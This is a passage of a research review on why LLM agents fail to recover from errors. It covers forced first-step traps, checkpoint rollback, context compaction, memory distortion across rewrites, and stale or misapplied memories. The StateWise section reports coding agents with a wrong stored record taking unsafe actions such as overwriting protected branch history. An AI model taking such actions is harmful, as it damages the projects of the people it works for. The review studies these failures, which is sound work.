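If an early mistake usually decided the outcome, the first turns would probably predict it better. But these predictors rely largely on features such as message length, repetition and words that signal an error, so they could easily miss a wrong assumption that looks reasonable. The models' internal activity in the early turns also predicted the outcome only weakly.

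### When the first step is wrong

Experimenters can separate the effect of an error from the difficulty of the task by choosing the agent's first action themselves. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* with questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts, for example from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and compared several rules for choosing the next link.

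For each question, the researchers identified "traps", first links that look promising but lead to a place from which the answer is much further away or out of reach. All the rules did about equally well when the researchers forced the agent to take a correct first link, and all failed when the researchers forced it into a trap, so the first action caused the difference between the rules.

| Rule for choosing the next link | Fell into a trap at the first step | Found the answer after a first error |
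|---|---|---|
| Take the link with the best score | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Keep the eight best partial paths | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Look two steps ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| Simulate whole paths and replan after each step | 17.8% | 29.7% |

With the first two rules, agents usually went wrong within the first few decisions and rarely recovered from these early errors. Looking two steps ahead helped them avoid errors and recover more often, wherever the first error occurred.

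The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning commits an agent too early. However, they represent such reasoning with a rule that takes the best-scoring link, whereas a model that reasons at length can weigh consequences before it acts. The paths are also short, mostly one to four links, so a first error uses up much of the available route. The researchers also defined a trap partly by how hard it is to reach the answer from there, which makes the complete failure after a forced trap less surprising.

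### Returning to an earlier state

If an error is hard to undo from the agent's current state, the software can take the agent back to a point before it happened, but it is difficult to know how far back to go. *PIVOT* (2026) looked for the right point in failed travel-planning runs by resuming them from earlier steps. It found that errors tend to become impossible to repair before they become visible, so going back to just before the first visible symptom may not be far enough.

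*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent itself choose which point to return to. Before each decision, the software saves a checkpoint of the context and the agent's workspace files. An agent that sees no way forward can pick an earlier checkpoint and write a note on what it has learned. The software restores that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

In one test, GPT-5.4 attempted 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met, and a run ended when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. The agent completed 62.2 per cent of the tasks when it could only carry on from its current state, and 87.8 per cent when it could also go back to an earlier one.

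One task shows the advantage of returning to an earlier point over restarting from scratch. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that carried on made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from scratch got the originals back but lost its finished repairs each time, and failed in 26 attempts. A third agent returned to the point just before it ran the catalogue program. This restored the original files and kept the repairs, and the agent then completed the task.

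The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No return to earlier states | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both, but adds no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context alone was worse than not going back at all, presumably because the agent then remembers files that no longer exist in that form. Without the note, the agent can make the same mistake again. Wang and colleagues' analysis of the 95 failed multi-agent runs points to the same problem. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

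The most direct comparison used 50 runs that had already failed and continued each from the same state in two ways. Agents that could only carry on rescued 8 per cent of the runs, while agents that could go back to an earlier checkpoint rescued 30 per cent.

The large gain on the 82 tasks probably overstates what users could expect elsewhere. The researchers built this benchmark themselves, and its tasks include many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which is where checkpoints help most. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, success rose only from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent. The agents also received reliable feedback after every submission, which many real tasks don't provide. The software restores only workspace files, so it can't take back a sent message or a payment.

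### Training models to correct themselves

Li and Cai try to train a model to recover from its errors without outside help. The model first attempts the same task several times. The software then looks for a point where attempts that began identically diverged and earned different rewards, or where one attempt started repeating itself. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider. The software restores the environment near that point, inserts the hint and lets the model continue. If the new attempt earns a higher reward than the old one, training makes the new attempt's actions more likely. The hint is left out of the text used for this update, so the model has to learn to change course without it.

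The trained models had the best overall average on the two benchmarks, though not the best result in every field. A higher score could mean a model makes fewer errors rather than repairing more of them. Li and Cai's further analyses suggest that the models learned to recognise and repair their own errors, but only "to some extent".

Most reinforcement learning rewards the final result, so a model gets only indirect guidance on when to backtrack. Li and Cai cite studies in which models that got better at solving tasks did not automatically get better at checking their work, and in which models recognised errors from other sources more readily than their own.

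Reasoning before answering doesn't guarantee recovery either. It protected Qwen3 models from self-conditioning in the addition task, but in Li and Cai's test, Qwen3-8B left about four in five of its wrong steps uncorrected even though it reasoned before its tool calls. The improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 shows that agents can get better at recovering, but training for self-correction may not be the reason, since the two models differ in many other ways.

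## What is lost when context and memory are repeatedly rewritten

An agent can correct an error only while its context, memory or environment still contains evidence against it. Compaction may delete that evidence, as may software that merges old notes into new ones.

### How compaction works

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compaction rule that several agent programs share. After each step, the program counts the tokens in the context. If the total exceeds a set budget, the program replaces the old text with a summary that fits the budget. It may keep the latest messages word for word; OpenClaw, an open-source agent, keeps the most recent turn.

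The instructions given to the summarising model influence what it keeps. Anthropic instructs Claude Code to keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and to drop redundant tool output.

The agent then continues until the context is full again. At the second compaction, the model reads the first summary and the messages since then, but it can no longer see the messages that the first summary replaced. If the first summary left out an early instruction from the user not to overwrite a certain file, later summaries can't restore it unless the user repeats it or the agent comes across it elsewhere.

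If each compaction kept a given detail with probability 0.9, the detail would survive ten compactions with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. But real summaries don't drop details at random. A model that treats a detail as important in one summary will probably keep it in the next, so some details disappear at the first compaction and others hardly ever disappear.

Developers can avoid summarising summaries. One version of the software in Cao and Xie (2026), *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, summarises each stretch of work separately and keeps all the summaries, so none is rewritten, but the context keeps growing. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with growing contexts, lists other options, such as deleting old text by a fixed rule or storing it in files that the agent can reopen.

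### What compaction does to a working agent

Min and colleagues tested OpenClaw's compaction loop on 147 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates through commands. The model MiniMax-M3 both did the tasks and wrote the summaries. The apps keep their data, so if a summary left something out, the agent could look it up again.

With budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, deleting the oldest messages worked as well as summarising them, or slightly better. Summaries were clearly better only at the tightest budget, where the agent solved 72.8 per cent of the tasks with summaries and 42.2 per cent with deletion. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history in the context.

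The researchers ran each task twice. As the budget shrank, the share of tasks solved in both runs fell further than the share solved in at least one, which means the agent solved more tasks in only one of the two runs. If compaction had only made some tasks unsolvable, both shares would have fallen by the same amount. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports the same pattern over three runs per task, and finds that agents with smaller budgets also need more steps.

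A small budget hurt performance more on longer tasks. Min and colleagues consider this consistent with damage that accumulates from one summary to the next. But longer tasks also go through more compactions, so they would fail more often even if every compaction did the same small, independent harm.

To find out what a single compaction changes, the researchers sampled the agent's next action many times with different versions of its history. They measured how far its choices were from those it made with the full history, with 0 meaning no difference. The distance was 0.149 when the agent read the previous summary and the new messages in full, 0.233 when it read an updated summary that covered both, and 0.289 when the new messages were missing. By this measure, the updated summary preserved about 40 per cent of the new messages' influence.

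Min and colleagues also let the agent act, to test whether its different choices were worse. At 590 compactions, they restored the apps to the same state and had the agent continue for up to five actions, either with the recent messages intact or with the summary in their place. With the summary, the first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail. From the second action on, the agent also repeated more of its earlier commands, apparently to recover lost information. This comparison isolates the effect of compaction, but five actions are too few to show whether the extra failures cause more failures later.

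Summarising the history also made agents less likely to stop when they had finished. At the point where a run should end, the agent stopped in 66.6 per cent of samples when given the full history, but in only 44.6 per cent when given a summary with a budget of 2,000 tokens. Deleting the oldest messages didn't have this effect, perhaps because it kept the latest messages, which show that the work is done.

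### When a plan becomes a fact

An omission can leave a gap that the agent may notice and fill. A distortion is harder to detect because the agent has an answer and no reason to look for another. Repeated rewriting can also turn an omission into a distortion:

| Stage | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | We plan to open a second clinic in March, if the council funds it. | |
| First summary | The user plans to open a second clinic in March. | The condition is missing. |
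| Second summary | The user is opening a second clinic. | The plan has become a fact, and the date is missing. |

Each summary stays close to the text it was made from, so a check of the second summary against the first might find nothing serious. Only a comparison with the user's message shows that the clinic may never open. This is why Lam and colleagues, who call such changes "semantic drift", want systems to check memories against an original record that the agent can't alter.

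*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) presents real examples from two systems that turn conversations into stored memories. One conversation mentioned Sharon Brown's hope of founding a sports academy and, separately, her supportive friends. The stored memory was that she was building the academy with their support. In another conversation, a man was learning the violin and had been playing the piano for four months. The stored memory was that he had been playing the violin for four months. The violin and the four months both appear in the conversation, so a check that looked for each fact separately could have passed the false combination.

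Liu and Zhao found that 78 of the 391 unedited memories they could judge, or one in five, contained a claim that the earlier conversation did not support. They then followed memories through repeated rounds of extraction and consolidation, in which a model merges and rewrites them. They counted two kinds of error, changes in when an event happens and changes in whether it is described as planned, uncertain or real.

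| Model | Error | At extraction | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | time | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | certainty | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | time | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | certainty | 12.0% | 92.6% |

These rates rise faster than they would if the risk were constant. If each of the four later rewritings had been as risky as the extraction, about 36 per cent of Gemma's memories and 30 per cent of Qwen's would have had a wrong time by round 4. This doesn't establish that one distortion makes the next more likely, because merging several memories may be riskier than extracting one. Liu and Zhao also call the trend descriptive rather than causal, because the set of memories and the settings of the models that wrote them changed between rounds.

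Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised models' failure rate on questions that depended on that memory by 84 to 93 percentage points.

Three models asked to reject unsupported memories before storage still accepted at least 59 per cent of them, even when they could read more of the earlier conversation. More thorough checking led to valid memories being rejected. When four details known to be true were added to the list that Gemma had to verify, the share of valid memories it accepted fell from 93.3 to 2.6 per cent. A system that used this check would have left out valid memories instead of storing distorted ones.

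### A playbook lost in one rewrite

Losses can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from AppWorld that involved Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps a playbook of useful strategies and rewrites all of it as it works through tasks. After 60 steps, the playbook had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model condensed the playbook to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved without a playbook.

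Losing the playbook's contents would explain a return to 63.7 per cent. The further drop of 6.6 points suggests that the remaining text misled the agent, although part of the difference may be chance. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse and consider it a risk of any method that has a model rewrite its whole context. Their evidence is a single case, which shows that it can happen but not how often.

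Their remedy is to store the playbook as a list of short entries and change only a few at a time. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. One model attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the list, so a language model cannot replace the whole playbook with a paragraph. A separate step removes entries that mean nearly the same thing as others. On agent tasks, the method scored on average 10.6 per cent higher than strong alternatives.

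Small edits preserve incorrect entries as well as correct ones. A false strategy would stay in the list, word for word, until the agent's experience on later tasks showed it was wrong. Long playbooks also aren't always best. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) argues that earlier methods tend to produce contexts that are too short or too long, and reports better results with contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

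### Passing a text through a model a hundred times

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied much longer chains of rewriting by having small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a passing car. When the other language was Thai, the driver had become a bus and the load a large rock by round 10. By round 100, the text described an explosion and a small car receiving compensation after a collision with the rock.

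The researchers split each new version into short statements and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge how many the original text supported. Translation through French, German or Dutch preserved most of the facts. Translation through Thai preserved the fewest, probably because the models had seen less Thai in training. When the text went through both French and Thai in each round, with a randomly chosen model for each translation, only 6.3 per cent of statements were still correct after 10 rounds, and 4 per cent after 100.

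This collapse in quality could have happened without errors multiplying. If each round spoiled 24 per cent of the statements that were still correct, about 6.4 per cent would be left after ten rounds. The losses then slowed because almost no correct statements remained.

How far a text drifts depends strongly on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. When models repeatedly translated English texts into French and back with the temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly during the first two rounds, then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. Stricter instructions to preserve the text also reduced the damage. When the models rephrased English texts instead of translating them, accuracy declined steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

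In other experiments, repeated paraphrasing settled into a cycle. For *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B paraphrase sentences 15 times. Each new version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, so the text alternated between two forms. In one example, successive versions called a US Senate rule a "safeguard", then a "protection", then a "safeguard" again. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched between models or prompts, and also appeared in repeated translation.

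The models with stronger cycles generally kept more of the original meaning, so settling into a cycle may limit how much meaning is lost. However, the procedure favoured stability, because the software generated ten candidates in each round and continued with the most probable one. A stable text can also be wrong, since a model may keep repeating an error from an early round.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tracked the length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity of texts over 50 rounds. They fitted a straight line that predicts the final value of each property from its initial value:

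final = I + s·initial

This has the same form as the feedback equation, with s as the gain over 50 rounds. The magnitude of s was below 1 for every combination of model, task and property, so repeated chains would settle at I/(1 − s) whatever the starting text. The pull toward this value was weakest when models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they could continue it freely. Tone and length don't measure accuracy, because a text can keep both while its facts change.

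These chains are harsher than compaction because nothing from outside can correct the text, whereas an agent can often reread its files. They are milder in that a translator can in principle keep everything, while a summariser has to leave something out.

### When a shorter context works better

The text that compaction deletes may be harmful. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) sort agent failures by whether information is missing from the context, degraded, buried under other text or polluted. A summary can lose or degrade information, but it can also remove the text that buries or pollutes it. For example, removing old turns helped Gemma3 12B in the running-total task.

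Li and colleagues also compared current agent programs, including Codex and OpenCode, on 113 software tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, Codex solved 55.8 per cent of the tasks and Pi-agent, a simpler program, solved 64.6 per cent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex solved 44.3 per cent and Pi-agent 13.3 per cent. The programs differ in their tools and instructions as well as in compaction, so the scores don't isolate the effect of compaction. When the researchers revised how Pi-agent handles its context, its success rate with DeepSeek rose from 72.3 to 75.4 per cent on 65 tasks they had not used to make the revision, a gain of two tasks.

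Cao and Xie isolated the effect more directly. They gave a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a list of 64 unrelated multiplications to solve in order. In most versions of the experiment, the software interrupted the reasoning every 2,048 tokens and let the model continue from the original question and at most 256 tokens of earlier text.

| What the model keeps after each cut | Correct answers |
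|---|---|
| Everything (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| An untrained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A trained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| An exact note of its progress and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

When its context was not cut, the model got fewer than 5 per cent of the last problems right, although they were no harder than the first. Any kind of cut prevented this collapse. Ordinary summaries worked no better than keeping only the latest text, as was also true in AppWorld at all but the tightest budget. Only 51.8 per cent of the untrained model's summaries recorded which problems were done. One summary read like a complete exercise, so the model solved that exercise and stopped.

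Cao and Xie trained the summariser by rewarding it when the reasoning model predicted much the same continuation from the summary as from its full reasoning. They made this comparison early in the reasoning, while the model still worked reliably, and did not need correct answers. After training, 90.0 per cent of the summaries recorded which problems were done. The method also helped on harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where it scored 10 points higher than uninterrupted reasoning when the model could write up to 128,000 tokens.

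The multiplication task suits compaction unusually well because the model needs only its place in the list, so the software can delete earlier work without losing anything else the model needs. The reasoning models were also small and were reliable only over short contexts. In AppWorld, where earlier steps matter, MiniMax-M3 did better with its full history than with OpenClaw's summaries.

Better summarising instructions can reduce that loss. Min and colleagues counted the blocked or repeated actions that followed each candidate summary, then had a model revise the instructions to produce summaries followed by fewer of them. They developed the instructions with MiniMax-M3 and used them unchanged with Kimi-K2.7-Code, which solved more tasks with the summaries than with its full history.

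## How errors in stored memory return in later tasks

In some tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household benchmark, an agent must examine an object by the light of a lamp. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, describe a wrong rule that a model drew from one such task and stored in an agent's memory. According to the rule, the task is finished once the object lies beside the lit lamp. The run from which the model drew the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule. The agent followed it and failed a lamp task that it could solve without memory.

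After a task, memory software usually stores either the run itself (the agent's actions, its observations and the outcome) or a rule that a model has drawn from the run. When a similar task comes up, the software retrieves what it has stored and adds it to the context. The agent acts on it, and the software stores the new run as well. A wrong rule can therefore mislead the agent whenever the software retrieves it, and the runs it has shaped may lead a model to write another rule with the same mistake.

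Even a careful model will infer some wrong rules, because a run may contain forty actions but has only one label, success or failure, which doesn't show which actions mattered. If the agent searched three empty drawers and then succeeded anyway, the model may store a rule to search drawers first.

### Copying a similar case

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest kind of memory, a store of past runs, in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They found that the more closely a retrieved case resembles the new task, the more closely the agent's output resembles the old output, an effect they call experience-following. This helps if the old output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and its new output then joins the store as a second bad example.

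Two proposed remedies are selective adding, which stores a run only if it passes a quality check, and selective deletion, which removes runs that have proved of little use. Together they raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points compared with storing every run.

Even an imperfect check on new entries can prevent most of the failures caused by copying wrong runs. Suppose an agent fails 10 per cent of its tasks after retrieving a correct run and 60 per cent after retrieving a wrong one. If the software stores every run, the share of wrong runs in the store rises until it matches the agent's failure rate, at 20 per cent. Copying has then doubled the failure rate, but the rate does not keep rising. If a check keeps out four in five of the wrong runs, the store settles at 2.5 per cent wrong and the agent fails about 11 per cent of its tasks.

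### Stored runs against stored rules

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared stored runs with stored rules over ten rounds, using three models and three benchmarks: ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop, and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. In each round, an agent attempted 50 practice tasks and its memory grew. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks that were never stored. The models' weights did not change, so only memory could make an agent better or worse.

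They also tested their own design, Anti-Persistence, which stores runs and outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the software either shows the agent similar past runs or has a model write guidance from them, such as a plan based on successes or a list of mistakes based on failures. It chooses according to what worked on similar tasks, and discards any guidance after the task.

These are success rates after ten rounds, averaged over the three benchmarks:

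| Model | No memory | Stored rules | Stored runs and rules | Stored runs | Runs with temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 35.6% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 59.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.4% | 61.6% | 67.6% | 65.2% | 68.2% |
| All three | 40.6% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 53.5% | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates these results. Stored rules were better than no memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. More memory made agents worse only in the sense that stored rules did worse than stored runs in seven of the nine. Adding rules to stored runs lowered Llama-4-Scout's score by about 10 points and Qwen3-Coder-Next's by about 5, but raised Gemma-4-31B's by 2. A weaker model may be less able to tell when a rule doesn't apply, although three models are too few to establish this.

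Stored memory sometimes made an agent perform worse than it did with no memory. ExpeL, an older method that keeps a list of rules, lowered Llama-4-Scout's score on ALFWorld from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent, but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's score on the same tasks from 70.4 to 88.0 per cent.

If errors built up from round to round, success should fall as the memory grows. Llama-4-Scout's success declined in later rounds when its memory held both runs and rules, most clearly on ScienceWorld, where it ended at 7.2 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent without memory. Its runs also became shorter, which may mean it gave up too early. The other results show no common downward trend. For example, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success on WebShop with stored rules went up and down.

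### Keeping guidance or discarding it

Anti-Persistence differs from a plain store of runs in several ways, so its lead doesn't show that stored rules are harmful. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a narrower test comparing two versions. Both let a model write guidance for the current task, but only one also saved it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
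|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Keeping the guidance removed almost all the benefit of memory for Llama-4-Scout. Its score of 26.7 per cent on ALFWorld is not clearly below the 29.3 per cent it scored without memory, because results varied by several points between repetitions. Qwen3-Coder-Next also did worse with the guidance kept, but it retained most of the improvement from memory.

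The loss may occur because the old guidance is wrong, because it is right for the task it came from but wrong for the next one, or because it distracts the agent from the fresh guidance and the runs.

Another experiment suggests that much of the harm can occur without one wrong rule leading to another. GPT-5.5 assessed the rules that Qwen3-Coder-Next had drawn from its WebShop runs, and the researchers added the ones it accepted to Anti-Persistence as a fixed layer of memory. The success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. Because the layer was fixed, wrong rules in it could not lead to new ones there, but runs influenced by the layer could still affect later guidance. The researchers give no margin of error for this experiment.

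### Does one wrong rule produce the next?

Wang and colleagues use the term "error reproduction" for the longer loop, in which a wrong stored rule influences a run and a model then draws a new rule with the same error from that run. Unlike reuse of the old rule, this loop can continue after someone deletes the original.

To test whether harmful rules led to other harmful rules, they recorded which stored rules were in the context during each run. When a model drew a new rule from some of those runs, they counted the rules that had been present as its parents. They flagged a rule as harmful if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on test tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they did not. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark they examined, rules with a harmful parent were more likely to be harmful than rules without one. The largest gap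 was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, the same combination in which keeping guidance did the most damage.

Differences in task difficulty could also produce this pattern, as they could with successive wrong steps in a run. If tasks that involve heating food are unusually hard, even correct rules about heating will look harmful. The labels are also noisy, because a rule could be labeled after agents had retrieved it in only three test runs. The researchers say they have not rechecked the totals against the original logs and don't know how many rules were in each group. They call the evidence descriptive and don't claim that it shows causation.

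They also break the process into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the runs behind a new rule had a harmful rule in their context, α the chance that the new rule is then harmful too, and η the chance that such a rule gets past any filter into the store. The chance that one round of rule-writing adds a harmful rule with a harmful parent is

q · α · η

For example, it is 12 per cent when q = 0.3, α = 0.5 and η = 0.8. A filter lowers η, and excluding suspect runs from the material lowers q. Wang and colleagues stress that α is not a growth factor, because it doesn't measure how many new errors each old one causes.

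If the software never deletes rules, every wrong rule survives each round (s = 1), so the gain in the feedback equation is above 1 as soon as wrong rules cause any new ones. The number of wrong rules would then keep growing. But correct rules accumulate too, and the agent reads only the few entries that the software retrieves. Its success depends on the share of wrong rules among those entries, which can stay level or fall even as the total number of wrong rules rises. The researchers do not measure how this share changes, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming long-run degradation is inevitable.

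Deleting a wrong rule does not remove the runs it has influenced or any rules a model has already drawn from those runs. This may be one reason pruning did not help much in the comparison. The version of AutoRefine tested, which regularly deletes the least successful fifth of the rules it has used often enough to judge, averaged 46.7 per cent, slightly below the 49.0 per cent for stored rules without pruning. But AutoRefine also retrieves and writes rules differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deletion.

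### What one bad record does

Experiments that plant errors deliberately give clearer evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of rules for AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, with one correct and one wrong rule for the same kind of situation. On 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23 per cent of the time with no rules, 40 per cent with the correct ones and 20 per cent with the wrong ones. The drop from 23 to 20 per cent is about one task, so most of the gap between correct and wrong rules came from the correct rules helping rather than the wrong ones doing harm.

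In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tracked planted errors through the memory of an assistant that remembers conversations and images. They started with questions the assistant could answer correctly, then changed the records that held the answer, either removing the fact (an omission) or replacing it with a plausible wrong value (a distortion). The conversation then continued to its end, while the assistant merged and updated its records as usual. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts, because even a harmless edit can alter a model's later output.

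| | Omission | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Error still in memory at the end | 65% | 80% |
| Wrong answers after the planted error | 28% | 45% |
| Wrong answers after the control edit | 3% | 2% |
| Difference | 25 points | 43 points |
| Wrong answers that quote the altered record | 62% | 97% |

Distortions did more damage than missing facts and were more likely to persist, perhaps because a missing fact can return when the conversation mentions it again. The assistant cited the distorted record in nearly every wrong answer.

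A distortion in memory raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image held the right value, but by only 10 points when another did. A system that merges duplicate records to save space may therefore remove its best protection against an incorrect record.

Jiang and colleagues then restored the original fact in the final memory and asked again. Of 267 wrong answers, 209 became correct, 55 were due to chance or also occurred after the control edit, and only 3 stayed wrong. The planted errors evidently persisted without doing much other damage to these answers. In terms of the feedback equation, s was high and there is little sign of r. But the researchers planted one error at a time, so they can't tell whether several errors would reinforce each other.

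### A stale fact about a code repository

Coding agents store facts about the projects they work on, and these facts can become wrong without anyone making a mistake. For example, a team may protect a branch of its code so that nobody can overwrite the branch's history. An agent whose memory still lists the branch as unprotected may then try to overwrite that history.

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding tasks, changing a single stored record in each. With the correct record, the agent handled 80.7 per cent of the tasks correctly and took no unsafe actions. With a wrong record, it handled 38.7 per cent correctly and acted unsafely in 42.7 per cent. With the record removed, it acted unsafely in only 9.3 per cent but still handled just 45.3 per cent correctly, because it often needed the missing information.

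They also ran 32 sequences of four tasks, resetting the conversation and the files between tasks so that only the stored memory carried over. With a correct record, the agent completed 91.7 per cent of the second, third and fourth tasks. With a wrong record it completed 1.0 per cent, and with no record it completed none, so the tasks could hardly be done without that information. One wrong fact caused nearly every task that depended on it to fail, and it could keep doing so indefinitely without producing another wrong fact.

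Their repair method checks the memory just before the agent takes any action with consequences outside the conversation. The software removes or changes one stored record and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the action depends on that record, so the software checks the record against the current state of the repository, or asks the developer if only a person can know the answer. It then corrects the record and has the agent plan again. With this method, the agent handled 93.3 per cent of the 150 tasks correctly, with no unsafe actions. In the sequences, a repair during the first task carried over, and the agent completed 92.7 per cent of the later tasks.

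A general reminder was much less effective. On a second set of 150 tasks, Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh its information, but let it decide what to check. The agent followed this instruction in 105 tasks and got only 42.0 per cent of the 150 right, compared with 88.7 per cent with the repair method.

Repair is easier in these tasks than it would be in a real project, because each task has only one faulty record and a simulated developer answers the questions. The problem does seem to occur outside the laboratory. In 100 coding sessions with real users, Peng and colleagues found 40 candidate cases in which an agent kept relying on old information after new evidence had contradicted it. A model proposed the cases, and the researchers kept those in which the cited messages and their order were correct.

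### True memories in the wrong place

A memory can cause errors even if everything in it is true. Suppose an assistant has stored that its user likes to skim novels. The user later asks it to merge a large product catalogue into a live shop for work, and because of that memory, the assistant chooses a "quick" check of the data instead of a "comprehensive" one.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, built 105 scenarios of this kind. Each combines a professional task with five or six memories from the user's private life. In the biased version, the memories all reflect one trait, such as impatience or thrift, while those in the neutral version are just as detailed but reflect no such trait. The researchers counted how often an important setting was worse than in a run without memories. Across the eight models tested, the rate was 5 to 12 per cent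 with neutral memories and 38 to 83 per cent with biased ones.

They also varied the share of biased memories from none to all, and found that a small share produced nearly the full effect. Removing most of the unsuitable memories may therefore achieve little if a few remain. But once those few are in the context, adding more makes little difference, so the damage levels off early instead of growing with the memory store.

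The high rates are a worst case, because a model revised each scenario over four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. They don't measure how often this happens to real users. When Dabas and colleagues swapped the memories between scenarios, so that their wording no longer matched the task, the excess over neutral memories fell from 43 to 18 percentage points for GPT-5.4, but only from 74 to 63 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

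The effect also persisted in three common memory programs, which automatically select what to store and retrieve. These often stored a preference as a general instruction, without the private setting it belonged to. Repeated rewriting produces similar distortions. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its rate from 50 to 33 per cent, still far above the 7 per cent with neutral memories.

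### Memories that help

Memory can still improve an agent's performance despite these errors. Lee and colleagues tested an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks from five benchmarks. Without memory, it averaged 79.5 out of 100. Three existing methods, including ExpeL, raised this to between 80.3 and 81.7. The researchers' own short lessons raised it to 87.0, and adding links to the lessons' sources raised it to 90.2.

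Each lesson in the WikiTrace system links to the complete run it came from and to a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons and can open these sources when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run. In one task, based on crafting in Minecraft, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links followed the incorrect lesson and failed.

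Average scores can hide harm, because a memory may help with some tasks and hurt performance on others. Lee and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent with memory failed a task that it usually solved without one. It failed 4.5 per cent of the time with linked lessons and 6.5 per cent with the lessons alone. When run again without memory, it failed 9.7 per cent of the time, since agents don't succeed on every attempt. A failure after retrieval is thus weak evidence that the memory caused it.

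The researchers also had a model examine 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. The model traced 52 per cent of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, and found no link to the memory in the other 48 per cent. The stored item was wrong in 20 per cent of all the failures. In the other failures traced to memory, the item was valid but did not fit the task, the agent misused it, or the memory held a better one.

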